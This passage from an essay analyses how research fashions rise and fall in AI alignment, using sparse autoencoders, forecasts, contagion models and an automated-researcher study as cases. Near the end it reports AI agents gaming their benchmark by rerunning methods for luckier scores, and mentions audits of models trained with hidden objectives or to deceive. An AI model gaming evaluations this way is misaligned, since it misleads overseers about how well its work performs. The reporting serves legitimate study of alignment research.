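Marks also argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, expectations of interpretability as a whole should fall. A 2026 Anthropic finding fits this view. Researchers gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a specific change to the situation would have changed that behaviour. Giving the agent one of three interpretability tools did not improve its predictions, although each tool had helped in earlier auditing games, where investigators look for faults that researchers have trained into a model. If results like this are common, part of the "SAE correction" was a correction of expectations for interpretability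 as a whole.

### What ordinary learning explains, and what it leaves out

Ordinary learning predicts that the same bad news will change people's minds by different amounts if they started with different hopes. In the SAE debate, for example, Marks wrote that many researchers had apparently seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents so thoroughly that nothing dangerous could be missed. He agreed that those researchers had to change their minds a lot. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, so he had to change his mind much less.

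A model that accounts for test results also explains why the methods had different outcomes. Companies kept RLHF, researchers stopped trusting CCS, and SAEs remained in use for exploration, all in line with the test results. A curve that describes only popularity gives no basis for predicting these particular outcomes.

The delay in comparing SAEs with a simpler method is harder to explain. In the discussion of DeepMind's report, a researcher recalled testing directions inside models in 2023, at about the time SAEs appeared. Subtracting the average activations of two groups had worked very well for steering and classification. The results were published only as one figure in a longer paper on another subject, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they had deserved more attention. In early 2025, the same method beat SAEs at detection and steering in AxBench. A strong alternative was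 therefore available from the beginning, but for more than a year few people compared the two.

Fashion is one explanation for this. Researchers could complete and publish a project that improved an SAE's reconstruction score, but finding that SAEs were no better than subtraction would have disappointed nearly everyone involved.

However, an early comparison might not have settled much. The first SAEs were small, and supporters could have dismissed any bad result by saying that larger ones would do better. Good SAEs for reasonably large models became freely available in August 2024, and AxBench appeared only about five months later. The avoidable delay was probably the first half of 2024, when even Nanda's team, which could train its own SAEs, was mostly improving a score.

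Competition for credit may also have influenced researchers' choices. It would explain why some people stay with an unpopular method, as Garriga-Alonso recommends, because they are more likely to be first on an uncrowded topic. But he gives scientific reasons for staying, and nobody has asked SAE researchers how much they think about rivals.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Researchers who continued to invest in SAEs look more like followers of fashion if the correction was predictable, but their investment looks much more reasonable if even well-informed critics expected success. Stephen Casper's expectations are useful evidence because he had long complained, in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, about the gap between interpretability research and practical engineering.

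In May 2024 Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. He assigned 80% to 99% to three kinds of attractive demonstration and at most 25% to each of seven more practical achievements. The paper included all three kinds of demonstration and none of the seven achievements. In *EIS XIII* (2024) he nevertheless reported that the paper had underperformed his expectations, with a score of −0.74.

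The negative score measures how far the paper fell short of Casper's expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were. He added 1 − p for each thing that happened and subtracted p for each that didn't, where p was his probability. The total is therefore the number of things that happened minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Although the paper disappointed him, he had predicted it very well. His forecasts had an average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

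On 11 October 2024, Casper published eight new predictions about the next big SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each one required SAEs, or a similar method, to compete with suitable baselines.

| What the next big paper would do | Casper's probability |
|---|---|
| Fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data | 60% |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% |
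| Detect anomalies | 20% |
| Fix a harmful behaviour absent from the training data | 15% |
| Finetune a model by adjusting SAE features | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model | 15% |
| Attack a model, or train it to resist attacks, through SAE features | 10% |
| Make a model robust to harmful behaviours absent from the training data | 10% |

Less than four months before AxBench, Casper, one of the field's best-known critics, was not forecasting a correction. His first item alone implies at least a 60% chance that the next big paper would show SAEs competing with baselines on a useful task. Nanda had also asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether SAEs or a related method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, and Casper thought that was too low.

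By the same scoring rule, a paper would have needed to achieve two of the eight to beat Casper's expectations, since the probabilities add up to 1.65. A member of DeepMind's team objected that this total was too high, because the team would probably publish any one such success by itself and might also publish SAE papers unrelated to practical tasks. The objection is fair, and it means a low score would partly reflect how laboratories divide their work into papers. Casper defended the total but promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one of the eight things and did it really well.

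After new work appeared in March 2025, he returned to the eight predictions in a post called *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, whose title suggests that he saw real progress. That same month, Anthropic published an audit in which four teams investigated a model that the company had trained to have a hidden objective. Their techniques included SAEs. But Marks, who worked on the audit, later said that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had been a good baseline. He took this as a sign that understanding the training data had been easier than researchers realised.

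A prediction market adds a little evidence. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* was about whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items from May 2024 within a year, and it resolved "no". Only the three demonstrations had happened at the start, so a "yes" required five of the seven achievements that Casper had considered unlikely. The market would probably have resolved "no" even if SAEs had been a moderate success.

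Some people saw the risk. *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), a workshop talk given at the end of 2024, was already assessing the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems. But all these forecasts and warnings concerned what SAEs would be able to do. None is known to have predicted that a leading team would move people off SAEs, which a forecast of the correction would have had to include. On this evidence, the 2024 investment was a reasonable bet with a known risk, although better tests could have reduced that risk sooner.

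### Three cases chosen because they boomed

RLHF, CCS and SAEs are the best-known cases because each became popular and then drew public criticism. Cases selected this way can't show how often a boom ends in disappointment. Suppose six alignment methods boomed and three of them later disappointed. Someone who studied only those three would see the same thing if they were the only methods that had boomed, even though the rate of disappointment would then be 100% instead of 50%.

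The causes of a boom are just as hard to judge from such cases. SAEs had a theory, free software and enthusiastic teachers. If 20 other methods had the same package and nobody rushed to join, the package does much less to cause booms than the SAE case suggests. Linear probes are slight evidence of this, because they took little compute and were routine and widely known, but never had a comparable boom. Perhaps a package also needs an exciting claim. But probes are a selected case too. Researchers pay attention to them now because they beat SAEs, and ignore unfashionable methods that stayed useless.

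The same problem affects the available accounts. Nanda, Marks, Garriga-Alonso and Casper all had strong enough views on SAEs to write about them in public. The best evidence for a cascade would be a student who chose another topic after reading one headline, but that student is the least likely to have left a record.

Selection bias matters less for details that played no part in choosing the cases. For example, the choice of SAEs did not depend on Gemma Scope coming out after most of the new designs, or on Marks and Nanda disagreeing about a test. Such details can still count for or against an explanation, but they cannot show how often alignment methods boom or how often the booms fail.

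Arb Research's annual surveys could supply a fairer sample. A researcher could take every agenda in an early edition, record when its tools became available, and count its papers in each later quarter. The sample would still miss ideas abandoned before anyone listed them, but most of it would be methods that never became famous.

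## Do small size and fast iteration make alignment different?

The main accounts of research fashion are based on cancer researchers, physicists and technology buyers, whose communities were much larger than that of alignment researchers. Alignment researchers also publish quickly, often in blog posts, and study models that companies soon replace. The field's small size and speed could both change how fast a boom builds and how often it ends in a mistake.

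### A few hundred people in a few places

A September 2025 tally of organisations counted about 620 full-time staff in technical AI safety, compared with roughly 300 in a 2022 estimate by the same person. Some of the increase probably comes from more thorough counting, because at the tally's own growth rate of 21% a year, 300 people would have become only about 530. The later tally still misses some people. For example, it lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18.

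On these figures, ten organisations employ nearly half of the field. The share in AI companies is much less certain. The tally counts a total of 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the research firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The search covered security and users' mental health as well as alignment, which raises the number. Even so, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI said the estimates were too low, and none offered a better figure.

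Oncogene research was a bigger field than alignment. In 1987 the US National Institutes of Health alone funded 648 oncogene projects. If each employed three people, which is a guess, about 1,900 people were working on one theory of cancer, three times the tally's figure for all technical approaches to AI safety combined. Supporters of the theory also had to persuade hundreds of separate grant holders, whereas a handful of team leaders at AI companies can redirect a sizeable part of alignment research.

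Mentoring programmes concentrate the choice of topics further. MATS, one of the best known, has trained 446 fellows in four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and they have co-written more than 150 papers. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. One large group of mentors includes dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, who pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some of the projects for about a week, then state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 fellows, equal to 13% of the 446.

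One estimate from spring 2026 puts the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. Many will not stay in the field, but experienced supervisors are scarce, so a topic that a few mentors like can become many newcomers' first project.

Mentors can spread a correction the same way. Nanda's MATS group now uses whatever tool suits the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning. Arthur Conmy, also at Google DeepMind, offers projects that test interpretability techniques against baselines.

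### How fast can a method spread?

Contagion models give a rough idea of how much size and speed matter. *The Power of a Good Idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2006) modeled the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that simplify calculations in particle physics, as an epidemic among physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. In the model, physicists who use the diagrams "infect" colleagues who don't.

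In the simplest model of this kind, the number of users N grows at the rate βN(1 − N/K), where K is the size of the field and β is the number of new users that each existing user brings in per month while almost nobody has adopted the method. Growth slows later because fewer people are left to convert. If the method starts with one user, it has K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−βt)) users after t months and reaches 90% of the field after (ln(K − 1) + ln 9)/β months.

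Suppose β is 0.5, so each early user brings in a new one every two months. A method then takes about 15 months to reach 90% of a field of 200 people, and about 24 months in a field of 20,000. The larger field has a hundred times as many people but takes only about 60% longer, because each new user brings in others. Doubling β to 1 halves both times, to about 7.5 and 12 months. The rate of spread matters more than size, and a large field where news travels fast can adopt a method sooner than a small field where it travels slowly.

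The difference in size affects only the early stage of a boom. Growing from 10% of the field to 90% takes 2 ln 9/β, or about 9 months when β is 0.5, whether the field has 200 people or 20,000. A boom in alignment should therefore seem to start suddenly, but it shouldn't end any sooner than a boom in a larger field with the same β.

Concentrating researchers in a few laboratories shortens the early stage of spread further. If a laboratory that employs 40 of the field's 200 people adopts the method on the first day, it reaches 90% of the field in about 7 months instead of 15. Training programmes could also raise β. Feynman diagrams spread partly because physicists who had learned them as young researchers took posts at other universities and taught them there.

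Nobody gives up the method in this simple model, so it can't produce a correction. Suppose instead that users leave at a rate of 0.1 a month. With β at 0.5, the method levels off at 80% of the field. If a bad result then stops all recruitment, half of the users will have left after about 7 months. At a departure rate of 0.05, losing half takes about 14 months. When news spreads fast, people can stop joining almost at once, but how soon existing users leave depends on their contracts and unfinished projects.

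Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that physicists who took up Feynman diagrams kept using them for a long time. This is unsurprising for a technique that works so well, and a disappointing alignment method could lose its users much faster. Nobody seems to have estimated β or a departure rate for any alignment method, so the numbers above illustrate the model's behavior and are not a forecast. Even a good fit would not prove that researchers had copied each other, because a tool that gradually becomes cheaper can produce a similar curve when every user decides alone.

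### Can a group share too much?

In an information cascade, people go wrong because they see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) found that people can settle on the wrong answer even when they share all their evidence, because they stop collecting evidence about an option once they have dropped it.

In an invented example, everyone knows that an established detector catches 50% of a model's lies. A new detector catches 60%, but nobody knows that yet. Three teams each test the new detector on five lies, and a team drops it if it missed most of the lies in the test results that team has heard about.

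If the teams don't communicate, each has a 32% chance of dropping the new detector by bad luck, even though it is better. All three drop it only 3% of the time. About 65% of the time they disagree, and the teams still using the new detector keep gathering evidence that may later persuade the others to return to it.

If the teams pool their results, they all judge by the same 15 trials. They are less likely to be misled than any single team, but there is still a 21% chance that the better detector catches fewer than half of the lies. If that happens, all three teams drop it at once, and nobody is left to discover the mistake. Otherwise they all keep it, so they agree immediately either way. Zollman found the same trade-off in simulations, where densely connected groups settled sooner but erred more often.

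In reply, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the settings of such models. Their paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), found that dense connections do noticeable harm only when the group is small and the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal or each round provides little data.

The same pattern appears in the example. With 15 teams instead of three, and so 75 pooled trials, the risk of dropping the better detector falls from 21% to about 4%. If there are still three teams but the new detector catches 80% of lies, the risk is 0.4%.

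Alignment meets the first condition better than its headcount suggests, because the condition depends on how many teams independently test a method. That number can be very small even when hundreds of people have an opinion about the method. Many of the disappointing tests of SAEs used SAEs from the same free collection, Gemma Scope, so a flaw in that collection could have skewed all of those results.

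Whether alignment meets the second condition depends on the question. Comparing an SAE with a linear probe on labelled data is fairly easy, because researchers can run thousands of trials and the gaps are sometimes large. It is much harder to find out whether a tool would reveal deception in a future model that is trying to hide it, because researchers can test this only on imperfect substitutes, such as models trained to deceive. Abandoning a tool too early is a more serious risk for questions like this one, so a few teams should probably keep working on it after the first bad results.

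Zollman's model also assumes that researchers always use whichever method they currently think best. Real researchers are more stubborn, and some like having an unpopular topic to themselves. Either tendency would keep some evidence coming in about unpopular methods.

### An advantage of small fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, found that large fields have a different problem, which is that citations go increasingly to already famous papers as a field publishes more papers per year. Their data covered 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%.

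Chu and Evans suggest that when a field publishes too many new papers for anyone to read properly, people fall back on the work everyone already knows, and even good new ideas have trouble gaining attention. This would give alignment an advantage, because its researchers can still notice an unexpected result from an unknown team.

The advantage may not last as the field grows, and it may already be smaller than it looks. Many alignment researchers also read and publish in general machine learning, an enormous field that supplies many of their tools. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, because researchers may keep citing an old paper that introduced a standard technique even when the new ideas they discuss are in other papers.

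### Faster corrections and shorter-lived findings

Informal publication speeds up corrections. Google DeepMind's team reported its disappointment with SAEs in a blog post, and other researchers could dispute the test in the comments. A journal might have taken months to publish the report and longer to publish the replies. The experiments were also quick by the standards of biology, where a laboratory may have to wait for animals to develop tumours.

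But models also change quickly, so a finding can be out of date before anyone has checked it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stays current for nine months. A team publishes a method for it after three months, and a careful comparison takes another six. The result arrives just as a new model replaces the old one, and supporters of the method can say the comparison no longer applies. If the comparison takes only two months, people have four months to use the result. Faster testing therefore helps most when testing speeds up more than model replacement does.

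Automation could make testing much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of AI agents that invent and test training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

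The agents were scored on the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that their method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a very low score on one benchmark pulls down the whole result. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%, although both have an ordinary average of 40%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used benchmark data.

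For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on them. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven.

That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents, unlike the researchers, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so part of its lead is probably luck.

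An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, or about $6 for each of the 150 methods. One researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' figure leaves out the graphics processors and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks, but testing one more idea has clearly become very cheap. A team now has little excuse for spending a year improving a method without comparing it with a simple rival.

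The tests have gaps that the scores don't show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. Rerunning can make a mediocre method look good if nobody counts the attempts.

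In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests the approach can work on advanced models. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on a hidden test would be.

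### Automated researchers follow fashions too

Making methods easy to test does not guarantee that they will be varied. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a family of methods related to RLHF. This looks like herding, but the agents did respond to evidence on two other faults, where they switched to preference optimisation when it started to produce better results.

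Chen and colleagues also had a language model judge reject ideas that were not novel enough. The winning methods became more unusual and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can therefore uncover something the usual approach misses, but it doesn't reliably produce a better result.

Sharing results seems to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. But it fits the reply to Zollman, since sharing should do little harm when feedback is quick and fairly clear, as it was for these agents.

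If many laboratories used agents built on the same model, the agents might all favour the same methods. The study did not test this, but it found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their average scores, comparing 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. People who want the agents to explore something different may have to keep them away from the usual approach, because the agents in this study could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

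The study also covers only faults that researchers can already measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such work is the easiest part of alignment research to automate, because researchers can test by experiment whether it succeeded. Conceptual work, such as an argument about how a superintelligent system would behave, is much harder to evaluate, because people must rely mostly on thinking about it, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. If automation makes measurable problems even easier to work on, the field could neglect other problems more than it does now. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because automated experiments could also improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work.

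### Do tractable problems crowd out important ones?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field already neglects its most important problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), he compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that people who work on the hardest problems usually make no visible progress, and many give up. People who find something easier get results, which bring attention, money and students. As a result, most of the field ends up working on tractable problems, even if everyone in it sincerely wants to solve alignment.

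This is a form of selection and doesn't require researchers to copy each other. It resembles Fujimura's idea of doable problems, but a doable problem may be a good way into a hard one, whereas Wentworth thinks most tractable alignment work will not help with the hard problems at all.

An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised called such blanket dismissals silly. He also thought theoretical work was neglected, but he listed several mainstream topics he considered valuable, including SAEs, which he called exciting. The disappointing comparisons of early 2025 weaken that example, but they don't show that Wentworth was right about the other topics. SAEs failed at some practical tasks, which doesn't mean that they address the wrong problem.

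Another theorist defended the mainstream because it produces results that can prove people wrong, while someone with a beautiful theory can deceive themselves for years if they never have to build anything. On this view, critics should show that their approach works better in at least one concrete case. This is fair when such a case exists, but Wentworth argues that the most important problems may not have one yet.

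A third researcher asked where one more person would do the most good. This seems the best way to frame the disagreement, because mainstream work can be valuable and still have too many people. In Kitcher's model, researchers crowd onto the stronger method even when an extra person would add more to the weaker one. The replies mostly defend the average value of mainstream work, and Wentworth would need to show that an extra person would add more to theory than to mainstream work. Nobody has measured this, and measuring it would be very hard because a theoretical breakthrough might be very valuable but almost never happen.

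Other researchers put more weight on individual taste than on tractability. One participant in an online argument about the popularity of interpretability said that a laboratory's investments depend heavily on what appeals to its leaders and on whether good people are available. Even the leaders may have limited control. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Mint reports that one person was the main author of the "constitution" that guides how Anthropic's Claude models behave.

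Personal taste matters more in a small field because individual choices don't average out. If five laboratory leaders each tossed a coin to choose between two equally good methods, at least four would choose the same one 37.5% of the time, and an observer could easily mistake this for a boom. With 100 leaders, the chance that at least 80 would agree is about one in a billion. Some booms in alignment could therefore have no cause beyond a few people's preferences, a possibility we can safely ignore in a field as large as cancer research.

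Similar laboratories should choose similar methods if tractability decides what people work on, but they should often differ if taste does. SAEs give some support to both views. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both invested heavily in SAEs in 2024, when there was plenty of tractable work to do on them, but took different approaches in 2025. The two companies had access to much of the same published evidence, so the difference is probably partly due to the taste of the people in charge, though their teams also had different goals and private results.
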